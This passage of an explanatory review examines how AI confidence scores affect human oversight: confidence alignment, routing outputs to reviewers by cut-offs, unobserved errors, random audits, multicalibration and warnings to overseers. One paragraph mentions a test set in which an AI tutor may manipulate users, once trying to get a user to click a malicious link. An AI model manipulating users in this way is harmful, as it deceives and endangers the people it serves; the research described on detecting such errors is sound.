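| Pulled towards the AI's confidence | Multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Of the three groups with the original scores, the least aligned had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). An auditor who compared the scores only with outcomes would have rated that group's AI the best.

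The researchers measured how often players' final guess was the more common colour in the pile, which is the best guess whatever card comes up. Among players who first guessed the wrong colour, those in the two better aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to finish with the right one than those in the least aligned group. Among players who first guessed the right colour, those in the better aligned groups were 1 and 2 points less likely to finish with it.

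Part of the 15-point difference comes from the kinds of mistake the cards caused. Suppose a pile is mostly red but the AI's confidence in red is below 50%. Cards pulled towards that confidence tend to lead the player to guess black too, and the AI then supports the mistake. Unbiased cards, or cards pushed away from the AI's confidence, more often lead the player to guess red, so the AI shares fewer of the player's mistakes. The researchers found that players and the AI disagreed more in the better aligned groups, which gave the AI more chances to correct players but also some chances to mislead them.

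Comparing the multicalibrated group with the least aligned group avoids this problem, because their cards were chosen in the same way and only the scores differed. The multicalibrated group's advantage was about 2 points, whether players began with the wrong colour or the right one. The evidence of an improvement was strong for players who began right, but the odds in favour of one were only 2.6 to 1 for those who began wrong. This smaller, 2-point advantage is the better guide to what a developer could gain by changing a display, though the adjustment removed less than half of the largest alignment error.

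The theorem doesn't fully explain the results either. In the preprint's appendix, the researchers calculated the accuracy of the best monotone policy in each group and found barely noticeable differences, but players' final accuracy differed more. Alignment seems to have affected both the best accuracy a monotone policy could achieve and how well people used the information they had.

### Learning when to trust each confidence

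An overseer who doesn't know the best policy has to learn it from outcomes, and alignment can make that easier. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures the difficulty by regret, the total loss from using imperfect policies while learning.

Suppose a person has *H* levels of confidence, the AI shows *B* different scores, and the person makes *T* decisions. Without alignment, every way of learning has some situation in which the expected regret grows at least in proportion to

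√(*H* × *B* × *T*)

With perfect alignment, their learning method keeps it at most in proportion to

√(*H* × *T* × log *T*)

The number of AI scores no longer appears in the formula because the best policy becomes a single cut-off for each level of the person's confidence. With four levels and ten scores, the learner has to find four cut-offs instead of learning what to do for 40 combinations. Each outcome also helps to assess every cut-off for that level of the person's confidence. If an output the AI scored at 70% turns out to be wrong, that counts against every cut-off low enough to have accepted it. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how difficulty grows but don't predict how many decisions a particular overseer would need.

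Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested computer learners on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, replaying each data set in 100 random orders. Learners that looked for cut-offs had lower regret than one that treated each combination separately, except in the income task. Alignment was imperfect in all the data, but the cut-off learners only required that, at each level of the person's confidence, a positive outcome be more likely when the AI's score was higher. This weaker condition often failed in the income data.

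The 60% and 80% example breaks it too. When unsure, a learner restricted to cut-offs would accept both scores and make 174 correct decisions out of 300, however much feedback it received. Accepting at 60% and rejecting at 80% would give 186 correct decisions. When the overseer is unsure, the score is effectively reversed, like the score many participants failed to use in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment. An overseer would also have to learn that the reversal applies only when they are unsure.

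The regret results assume that the learner finds out the truth whatever they decide. An overseer who accepts a draft without checking it may never learn that it was wrong. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave learning from such incomplete feedback for future work.

### Letting a rule combine the two judgements

If overseers find it hard to combine a score with their own view, software could do it for them. Nalisnick and colleagues analysed whether the combined prediction is still calibrated. They assumed that the person and the model were both calibrated, each within its own grouping of cases. The person gives only an answer, and a rule combines it with the model's probabilities.

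They prove that the best such rule preserves the model's calibration but, under fairly general conditions, not the person's. A "yes" doesn't show whether the person was 60% or 95% sure, so the rule can't distinguish between the two. In a simulation, the combined prediction had an ECE of 0 when they sorted cases by the model's groups. When they sorted cases by the person's groups, the ECE was 0.09 if the person and the model used related information and 0.14 if their information was independent.

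Another common rule multiplies the model's probability for each possible answer by how often the person responds as they did when that answer is true. It assumes that the person and the model make independent errors. Suppose both examine the same scan, and cancer is as likely as not beforehand. The model gives an 80% chance of cancer, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time says "cancer". The rule multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by another 4, and the result is 94%. But if the model has already used all the relevant information in the scan, the doctor's agreement adds nothing, and the chance is still 80%. An overseer who doesn't use this rule could make the same mistake by becoming more certain because they agree with the AI.

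Improving the model's calibration therefore does not always improve the team's predictions. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on images that 145 people had classified, varying how well calibrated the model was. The best calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions. They also ran a test on skin lesions, in which the model saw only the image and simulated people knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. In that test, the best calibrated model did give the best combined predictions. Calibration seems most useful to a team when the person contributes evidence the model lacks, which is also when a calibrated score can conflict with the person's view.

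Assigning each case to either the person or the model can also go wrong, because the software that assigns cases may lack information the person has. Suppose the model is 75% sure on a group of cases, and a reviewer is right on 90% of the half whose customers they know but only 50% of the rest. The reviewer's average is 70%, so software without a record of which customers they know will give every case to the model and get 75% right. Sending the familiar half to the reviewer would raise this to 82.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that software generally cannot reach the ideal division of work when the person relies on information the software doesn't have.

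No simple rule avoids all these risks. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and others that any fixed, non-trivial way of combining two calibrated predictors will sometimes do worse than the weaker of the two.

### Overseers who are neither monotone nor consistent

The alignment theorems apply to people who trust an output more when their own confidence or the AI's rises. Real overseers may not behave this way, but on average the people in these studies did. Players in the card game guessed red more often when their own or the AI's confidence in red was higher. In the four earlier tasks, people's confidence also moved further upwards when the advice was more confident, whatever they had thought at first.

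Evidence from experts is less direct. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, clinicians changed their decisions more when they had started further from the AI's recommendation, with correlations of 0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer. Very few moved away from the AI's advice. But the change and the starting distance are both calculated by subtracting the clinician's first decision, so random errors in that decision would produce a positive correlation even if the AI had no influence. The result also concerns the distance between the clinician's first decision and the AI's recommendation rather than the AI's stated confidence.

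People's behaviour can be monotone on average even if many individuals' behaviour is not. Each player in the card game saw only 24 rounds, all with different types of pile, so the researchers couldn't measure whether individuals were consistent. If some people's behaviour isn't monotone, the theorem's limit doesn't apply to them, and they might do better or worse than it predicts. In the dot experiment, more than half of the people with the reversed score apparently learned to trust low scores more than high ones. The monotone assumption is therefore a better description of how people usually behave at first than of the limits of what they can learn.

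The theorem still applies to a monotone overseer who is inconsistent, because it already allows different decisions at the same pair of confidences. Inconsistency is a greater problem for attempts to fix the score. Multicalibrating the score to the overseer's confidence works only if "unsure" keeps roughly the same meaning. The card game's adjustment pooled data from many players, so someone whose "very confident" meant what others called "fairly confident" got a correction designed for other people.

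Alignment doesn't require the overseer's confidence to be calibrated, as long as higher confidence goes with a higher chance of being right. But overseers who misjudge their own accuracy can still make bad decisions. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, asked 94 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI. The AI was right on six of the ten profiles where its confidence averaged 60% and nine of the ten where it averaged 90%. Participants whose own confidence was worse calibrated tended to over-rely on the AI more (a correlation of 0.34) and also to under-rely on it more (0.40).

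Those correlations may partly reflect skill at the task. Ma and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance or under-reliance whenever the final answer was wrong, and people who are bad at a task tend to be worse calibrated and to get more answers wrong. A later experiment of theirs is better evidence because it compared people who had help calibrating their own confidence with people who didn't. The help improved performance and led people to reject fewer correct AI answers, but it didn't stop them from accepting wrong ones.

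## When confidence decides what people review

An overseer can weigh a confidence score against their own view only if they see the output. In many organisations, software accepts any output with confidence above a cut-off, and people review only the rest. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way of dividing labelling work between people and language models.

Some classifiers accept cases above an upper cut-off, reject cases below a lower one and send those in between to a person (Muric and Minton, 2026, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*). A bank might block a payment with a fraud score of 98%, let through one with a score of 3% and ask someone to look at one scored at 60%.

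Routing saves a lot of work. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a router that Pinterest uses to find low-quality content among items that simpler models can't settle. The router passes 42% of these items without review, up from 20% under the previous system, and is estimated to miss a slightly smaller share of the bad ones.

Using confidence to decide what people review can be accurate when confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a rule that sends a page to full review unless the model is at least 99% confident in every field. The rule sent 97% of the pages with errors to full review. Of the 2,702 pages that skipped full review, 19 contained an error.

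### An overconfident regime above the cut-off

Suppose a company's chatbot drafts 1,000 answers, and reviewers see only the drafts with confidence below 85%. Assume for now that they correct every error they see. The table compares two faulty scores:

| Topic | Drafts | Wrong | Accuracy | Uniformly overconfident score | Regime-dependent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 750 | 9 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 97% |
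| Refunds | 200 | 60 | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Customs | 50 | 15 | 70% | 90% | 97% |

The uniformly overconfident score does more damage at first. It never falls below 85%, so nobody reviews anything and customers receive all 84 wrong answers. With the regime-dependent score, reviewers see the refund drafts and correct 60 errors, but the other 24 reach customers.

But the company can fix the uniform error by raising the cut-off to 95%. Reviewers then see all the refund and customs drafts, and only the nine billing errors get through. The company could also always review the least confident quarter of the drafts, which would give the same result even if it didn't know the scores were too high. That rule depends only on the order of the scores, which a uniform error doesn't change.

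Neither remedy works for the regime-dependent score. The customs drafts are marked 97%, like the billing drafts, so they still pass a cut-off of 95%, and a cut-off above 97% would send all 1,000 drafts to reviewers. Reviewing the least confident quarter would add 50 drafts picked at random from the 800 marked 97%, which would catch one or two of the 24 errors on average. A calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem either, because 776 of those 800 drafts are right, which is exactly 97%. The regime-dependent score is also closer to the truth on average, off by about 3 points per draft compared with 5.5 for the uniform one.

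A stricter confidence cut-off can even lower accuracy in some kinds of case. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained image and text classifiers on five data sets, then raised the confidence a prediction needed to be accepted. Average accuracy among accepted predictions rose in all five. But on identifying hair colour in celebrity photos, accuracy fell in the group where the model already did worst, because the model tended to be more confident there when it was wrong than when it was right. On a task about logical relations between sentences, accepting only the more confident half of predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

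Another task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one. Those patients may not have been treated yet, so they are the ones a hospital most needs to find. A stricter confidence cut-off sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the group the model did worst on.

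When confidence is too low in some kinds of case, reviewers spend their time on outputs that are already right. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so leaving uncertain cases to unaided human judgement can also widen existing disparities.

### Errors that nobody opens

Routing also determines which errors the company learns about. With the regime-dependent score, reviewers opened 200 drafts marked 70%, found 60 errors and corrected them all. Since 70% of those drafts were right, the score looks perfectly calibrated in the company's records, which don't include the 24 errors in drafts that nobody opened.

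Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and others. Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias. If only patients who screen positive get a definitive test, nobody counts the sick patients whom the screening missed.

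Li and Steyvers's participants had feedback on every answer, but these reviewers get none on drafts above the cut-off, however many drafts they check.

When the error is uniform, reviewed drafts help the company estimate how accurate the unreviewed ones are. If reviewers find that drafts marked 80% are right only 55% of the time, they have good reason to suspect that 90% is too high as well. This doesn't work if every score is above the cut-off, as with the uniformly overconfident score at 85%, because the company then has no reviewed drafts to learn from. With regime-dependent error, the refund drafts that reviewers see provide no evidence about the customs drafts that they don't.

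Even the records of reviewed outputs can make the AI look more accurate than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found, in an experiment with 410 annotators, that people who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them. When the researchers graded the model against the resulting labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher on some labels than when they graded it against labels from unaided people.

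These gaps matter more if the company retrains its model on the records. Gao and colleagues warn that naive retraining on observed feedback can amplify a model's blind spots. Filling the gaps with AI labels can also leave a model highly confident in more of its errors. In a study of hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers trained on human labels with those trained on labels from language models. With human labels, 2% to 14% of the classifiers' errors had confidence above 90%. With labels from two of the language-model set-ups, the ranges were 11% to 30% and 21% to 39%. A router would therefore send fewer of those classifiers' errors to people.

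### Routing bookkeeping transactions

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, tested routing on records from an accounting platform. A model predicts how to categorise each transaction, including its vendor and account, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects the prediction. Over the six months of records, 483 bookkeepers reviewed 541,621 predictions and confirmed 71% of them.

The model's confidence ranked its predictions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.662. Recalibration fixed the calibration but raised the AUROC only to 0.672. Sinha and Pandey therefore trained a second model to estimate the chance that a bookkeeper would confirm a prediction. The second model used the first model's confidence, how unusual the amount was for the vendor, and how often bookkeepers had confirmed earlier predictions for the same vendor, category and client. Its AUROC was 0.845 on clients that were not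 in its training data.

They then calculated what would happen if bookkeepers reviewed only 20% of these clients' transactions. Routing by the model's own confidence would leave 36.3% of the needed corrections unreviewed, compared with 29.1% for the separate estimate. Of the transactions that the separate estimate would send to bookkeepers, 92.5% needed correction, which implies that about 261 in every 1,000 did. The other figures in this table follow from that:

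| How the software picks the 20% | Corrections left unreviewed | Number per 1,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 80% | 209 |
| Model's own confidence | 36.3% | 95 |
| Separate estimate | 29.1% | 76 |
| Perfect ranking | 23% | 61 |

The 20% limit accounts for most of the unreviewed corrections, since even a perfect ranking would leave 61. Routing by confidence leaves 34 more, and the separate estimate recovers 19 of those.

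Sinha and Pandey's results suggest that the improvement came from better information rather than better calibration, to which they attribute it. Recalibrating the model's confidence hardly improved its ranking, but the separate estimate also used the record for each vendor and category. Vendors and categories are kinds of case, and the model's confidence apparently had a large grouping loss, meaning that it left out much of what they reveal about the model's accuracy.

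These results warrant caution because Sinha and Pandey work for Docyt, the company whose product they studied, and they replayed old records instead of testing the routing in live use. A "correction" is also only a bookkeeper's decision to change the prediction, and some bookkeepers were unreliable. The study identified many bookkeeper-client pairings in which the bookkeeper rarely revised their own work. In 577 of these, only 5.2% of the corrections that other reviewers later checked survived. The separate estimate may therefore partly predict bookkeepers' habits rather than the model's errors.

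The records also came from people's decisions on transactions at every confidence level. If the company began to pass 80% of transactions automatically, it would stop collecting corrections for the vendors with the highest estimates. Like any other routing score, the estimate would miss errors on those vendors' transactions unless people kept checking some of them.

### Whether people can correct what they receive

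Routing also assumes that people will do better than the AI on the outputs they review. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long texts, puzzles and deceptive AI behaviour. They used 122 questions, drawn from those in each data set on which the model was least confident. The model got 37.7% of them right. People working alone got 28.4%, so giving these questions to people without help would have lowered accuracy.

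Another group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table shows how their accuracy compared with that of people working alone:

| Questions | Number | People alone | People shown two answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |

The gain in cases where the AI was wrong was not statistically significant. Participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. However, the margins of error of the two gains overlap, so the study doesn't firmly establish that the help was less useful where the AI was wrong.

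Overall, people who saw the two answers got 38.3% of the questions right, almost the same as the model alone. Replacing the model's answers with theirs would have corrected about 19 of its 76 wrong answers but made about 18 of its 46 right answers wrong.

A low score therefore shows that the model may be wrong, but not that a person is likely to do better. Many questions that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Across the full test set of 952 questions, the best routing rule raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The participants were laypeople, though, and some of the questions were difficult even for experts. A bookkeeper who knows a client's accounts should correct far more of the errors sent to them than the participants did.

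Confidence can also keep people away from cases where they could help. In the study's subtask interface, where only low-confidence subtasks required a person's input, people received 49% of the subtasks for factual search questions but only 4% for Hidden Agenda, a set of conversations in which an AI tutor may be manipulating the user. People working alone judged these conversations about as well as the model did, and noticed some kinds of manipulation that it missed. In one conversation, the tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the case into ten subtasks about gardening and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

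### Random audits

Reviewers can get the missing feedback by checking some of the passed outputs at random. Lawyers already do this when software helps them search for documents relevant to a case. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal evidence, describes the elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents that would otherwise go unread and count how many are relevant.

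The sample size depends on how common the errors are. If a share *p* of outputs has the error in question, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The customs drafts in the earlier example are 5% of all drafts, and 30% of them are wrong. Wrong customs drafts are therefore 1.5% of the total, so *p* = 0.015:

| Chance of finding at least one customs error | Random drafts to check |
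|---|---|
| 50% | 46 |
| 90% | 153 |
| 95% | 199 |
| 99% | 305 |

Checking only drafts marked 97% would reduce the 199 to 159, because customs drafts make up a larger share of those drafts. But if auditors noticed only half of the errors in the drafts they checked, the 199 would rise to 398. Auditors who see the AI's answer may well miss errors, as Xu and colleagues' participants did.

Small audits can be falsely reassuring. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed 24 random items that a language model had labelled from clinical trial documents, all from outside the low-confidence set. They agreed with the model on every item. If 1.5% of the items had been wrong, a sample of 24 would still have contained no errors about 70% of the time. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) also found that partial checks reveal least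 when a large output contains only a few errors.

The company could also find errors without discovering the regime. If it checked 200 of the drafts marked 97%, it would expect to find about six errors, which is consistent with the 97% mark. About four of the six would be customs errors. To discover the regime, someone would have to sort the sample by topic and notice that those four came from only 12 or 13 customs drafts. If the regime didn't match any topic, as in Qwen3-8B's answers, sorting by topic wouldn't reveal it, and the company would need an automated search for regimes.

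Audits can also adjust the cut-off automatically. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose reviewing everything below the cut-off and a random share of what is above it. Suppose the company spot-checks 5% of the passed drafts and wants at most 10% of all errors to escape review. Each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors among the passed drafts, so it raises the cut-off sharply. Each error found below the cut-off lowers it by 1/170 as much.

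Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping review approaches the target as errors accumulate, even if the confidence scores are badly miscalibrated. The proof assumes that auditors never miss an error. In most of their experiments, which included screening chatbot responses for harmful content, the share was close to the target.

A hidden regime means people must review more drafts to meet that guarantee. In the chatbot example, the company could let about eight of the 84 errors escape. With the uniformly overconfident score, it could stay within that limit by reviewing about 300 drafts (the 250 refund and customs drafts and about 50 billing drafts). With the regime-dependent score, it would have to review about 720 (the 200 refund drafts and about 520 of the 800 drafts marked 97%). The guarantee also covers all errors together, so it doesn't limit how many come from one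 topic. With the regime-dependent score, about five of the eight escaping errors would be in customs drafts, which make up 5% of all drafts.

Audits should include reviewed outputs too, because reviewers make mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only unread documents can overstate the share of relevant documents that a search has found. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have marked as relevant.

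Random checks are much more efficient when auditors know where to look. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose auditing whether staff at AI companies understand the work that AI does for them. They calculate that if 5% of projects would fail, auditors need 45 random audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure, and they recommend using signs of risk to choose projects when failures are rarer. If the chatbot's company already suspected customs questions, checking nine random customs drafts would give it a 96% chance of finding an error, whereas it would need to check 199 drafts of all kinds for a 95% chance.

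## Correcting confidence by kind of case and warning overseers

Once audits show that customs drafts marked 97% are right only 70% of the time, the chatbot's company can correct the score on those drafts or warn reviewers about them. A corrected score helps anyone who takes scores at face value, while a warning relies on people to make the adjustment themselves. Researchers have mostly judged corrections by calibration error and warnings by what people do, so much less is known about whether corrections improve human decisions than about whether warnings do.

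### How multicalibration corrects a score

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined multicalibration and proposed an algorithm for achieving it. The algorithm needs cases with known outcomes, a list of groups and a tolerance. It looks for a group and a score level where accuracy differs from the score by more than the tolerance, then shifts those scores by the size of the gap. It repeats this until it finds no more gaps that large.

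If the groups are "billing" and "tax" and the tolerance is 5 points, the scores on the reviewer's 200 drafts need only two adjustments. The billing score rises from 90% to 98%, and the tax score falls to 82%. A second search then finds no gaps above the tolerance.

Repeating the search matters more when groups overlap. Suppose half the drafts on each topic answer long questions. The AI is right on all 50 short billing questions, 48 of the 50 long ones, 46 of the 50 short tax questions and 36 of the 50 long ones. Adding "long questions" as a third group gives these steps:

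| Step | Drafts checked | Share right | Change to their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Billing, at 90% | 98% | Raise to 98% |
| 2 | Tax, at 90% | 82% | Lower to 82% |
| 3 | Long questions, at 98% | 96% | None, since the gap is under 5 points |
| 4 | Long questions, at 82% | 72% | Lower to 72% |
| 5 | Tax, at 82% | 92% | Raise to 92% |

Step 4 lowers the confidence on long tax questions to 72%, which leaves only the short ones at 82%. Those are right 92% of the time, so step 5 raises their confidence to match. The reviewer would then see 98% on billing drafts, 92% on short tax questions and 72% on long ones.

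Each shift brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Shifting a batch of scores by a gap *g* lowers the batch's average squared error by *g*², and the four shifts together lower the Brier score of the 200 drafts by 0.0114. The entire improvement comes from reducing the grouping loss, which no correction based on the score alone can do. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the algorithm has to stop eventually.

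A company also needs to correct drafts that arrive later. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original description of the algorithm doesn't cover this, and solves it by saving the shifts in a list and applying them in order to each new case. A new draft about a long tax question would start at 90%, drop to 82% at step 2 and then to 72% at step 4.

### The cost in data and the choice of groups

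The example assumes that the share right among 50 drafts is the AI's exact accuracy. In practice, that share typically varies by about 5 points by chance, so the algorithm could flag a regime where there is none. Repeating the search makes this worse, because each shift changes which cases share a score and therefore which gaps the algorithm tests next.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by restricting what the algorithm learns from the data. For each batch, the algorithm submits its current average score. It receives only a confirmation if the score is close enough, and a new estimate only if the gap is large. A small amount of random noise in the replies keeps it from fitting the details of the sample.

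Their guarantee requires a number of labelled cases that grows roughly in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Halving the tolerance multiplies the requirement by about 45, and making the smallest group a quarter of the size multiplies it by 8. Extra groups add little to the data needed if they aren't smaller than the existing ones, but the computing time grows in proportion to their number.

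That formula is a worst-case guarantee, but checking rare groups takes a lot of labelling by any calculation. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 labelled cases. If customs questions made up 0.5% of drafts, the company would have to label about 50,000 random drafts to find 250 about customs, unless it already knew to look for them.

### What it adds to ordinary recalibration

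Multicalibration often adds little for models that are already well calibrated. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine data sets of tables, images and text. For each data set they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as people over 60 or reviews containing the word "book", and measured the calibration error in the worst group. This table compares the original algorithm with isotonic regression, which uses only the score:

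| Model and data | No correction | Isotonic regression | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree, medical survey | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

DistilBERT is a small language model, trained here to spot toxic comments. Isotonic regression helped it more than multicalibration did, so much of its error was probably common to all the groups. For ResNet-56, which rated product reviews, multicalibration helped much more, as one would expect if the groups had different errors. Multicalibration lowered the worst-group error in five of the six image and language experiments.

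The three figures of 0.104 match, apparently because the best setting gave the algorithm all the training data and left none for training the model. Hansen and colleagues let the algorithm use anything from 5% to 100% of the data, and on the medical survey its results matched to the third decimal for all six kinds of model they tested. If the algorithm did get all the data, it replaced the decision tree and the naive Bayes model instead of correcting them.

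Multicalibration can also reduce accuracy, because the data used for the correction is no longer available to train the model. The correction itself should do little harm, since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it barely increases a predictor's squared error and often lowers it. In practice, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5% for the neural network on the medical survey and from 86.7% to 84.8% for ResNet-56. Reusing the training data for the correction usually didn't help, and sometimes made the worst-group error much larger.

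The results also depended heavily on the algorithm's settings, and finding good ones took hours of computing. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to rounding, because the algorithm re-sorts the scores into a fixed set of levels at every step. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether it brings the worst group's error below an acceptable level.

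This advice may not carry over to the confidence of large language models. Hansen and colleagues trained their models on the task itself, and the largest had about 90 million parameters. They cite Detommaso and others, who used multicalibration to improve language models' confidence. Detommaso and others found that the standard algorithm overfits easily, so they stopped it early and adjusted the score levels as it ran. On larger language models, isotonic regression was less consistent than Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's local correction.

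The earlier calculations suggest that correcting the score would help an overseer who takes it at face value, but none of these studies tested whether people made better decisions. The closest experiment is the card game, where Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez multicalibrated the scores to players' confidence and improved the players' guesses by only about 2 percentage points. Nobody appears to have tested how correcting confidence by topic or another kind of case affects overseers.

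### A separate signal for unfamiliar inputs

A developer can add a second score for how closely an input resembles the training data, instead of correcting the confidence score. This requires only the training inputs and the model, not outcomes. One common method records the network's internal activations for the training examples in each class. It then measures how far a new input's activations are from the nearest class, using the Mahalanobis distance to account for how widely each class spreads.

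In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park and colleagues tried the method on three medical classifiers. They set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar inputs passed:

| Classifier | Accuracy on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Share flagged | Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92% | Photos of faces | 100% | Not applicable |
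| Skin lesions | 92% | Lesions from another image collection | 10% | 74% |
| Lung sounds | 79% | Sounds from online videos | 98% | Not applicable |
| Lung sounds | 79% | Recordings from another stethoscope | 46% | 2% |
| Parkinson's disease | 82% | Healthy people imitating patients | 98% | 27% |

The method worked best on cases that people can easily spot without it. The skin classifier labelled every face as a vascular lesion, but anyone who looks at the photo can see the mistake. Lesions from another collection look like any other lesions, and the method flagged only 10% of them, compared with the 5% of familiar images it flagged by mistake. A second method flagged 26% of them. The Parkinson's data were an exception, perhaps because the imitated tremors differed in ways that are hard to see in a graph of movement.

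Park and colleagues then showed such a score to 192 laypeople. Each participant saw 24 hypothetical results from apps described as 90% accurate, and half of the results came with the score. Participants trusted a result more when the score was high and less when it was low. The score had a smaller effect on whether they would make a medical decision based on the result (an effect size of 0.18, compared with 0.39 for trust).

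Participants also picked which of five new inputs they thought the model would handle confidently. The overlap between their choices and the right ones, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement data. But their decisions had no consequences, and the study didn't measure whether people accepted right results and rejected wrong ones.

The display's label, "confidence score", could itself mislead people. Park and colleagues scaled the score so that about 95% of familiar inputs scored between 90 and 100, but the lung classifier was right on only 79% of familiar recordings. Someone who read a score of 95 as a 95% chance of being right would be overconfident about familiar cases.

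### Warnings and endorsements

Warnings have improved people's decisions when attached to particular cases. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who see an AI's numerical prediction and adjust it. An AI can predict well on cases that resemble its training data (inliers) but err on those that don't (outliers), so people should adjust its predictions more on outliers.

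Participants in the first online experiment adjusted the AI's forecasts by amounts that were too similar for inliers and outliers. Suppose an AI's forecasts are 2 units too low on inliers and 10 too low on outliers. Someone who adds 6 to every forecast is right on average but off by 4 each time. People who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind.

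This experiment comes close to comparing uniform error with error that depends on the kind of case. People who saw only outliers had an AI that was wrong in one consistent way, and they corrected it much better than people who had to make two different corrections. However, the AI's errors were in its predictions rather than its confidence, and people may learn to correct a forecast more easily than a probability.

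In the second experiment, some participants saw a warning when a case's features marked it as an outlier, and others saw an endorsement when the features marked it as an inlier. The warning reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. If those reductions applied to the first experiment, people with mixed cases would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people with only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages still helped when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

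Warnings about an AI as a whole have worked less well. When Li and colleagues told participants that the AI was overconfident, the participants switched to fewer of its right answers as well as fewer of its wrong ones. That warning gave people a reason to distrust every answer, whereas a warning shown only on outliers lets them trust the other answers, and an endorsement encourages that trust. The tasks differed too much to prove that this explains the different results, but other attempts to tell people about an AI's weaknesses follow the same pattern.

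### Teaching people where a model fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of showing people a short note whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. The 225 participants detected fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. About a third worked alone, a third saw a simulated AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and the notes.

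Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. For the hotel reviews, the weak groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A note might tell participants that the AI was 20% accurate on one of these types of review. For birds, the notes named pairs of similar species that the AI confused. Everyone with the AI was told that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on 73% of the 30 cases.

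People who saw the AI's answers and the notes were about 14 points more accurate on reviews and 8 points more accurate on birds than people working alone. On satellite images, where people alone were already about 90% accurate, the difference wasn't significant. Adding the notes to the AI's answers didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks, but with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

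On bird identification, people with the notes did better than either people or the AI alone. On hotel reviews, they got about 70% right, which was worse than the AI alone, although the notes could have helped them beat it easily. When an AI is right 20% of the time on a two-choice task, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them whenever a note appeared would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%.

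Participants who saw the notes relied on the AI more in all three tasks, and their accuracy on the weak groups ranged from unchanged to significantly better. They may have relied on it more because the absence of a note suggested that the AI handled that case well.

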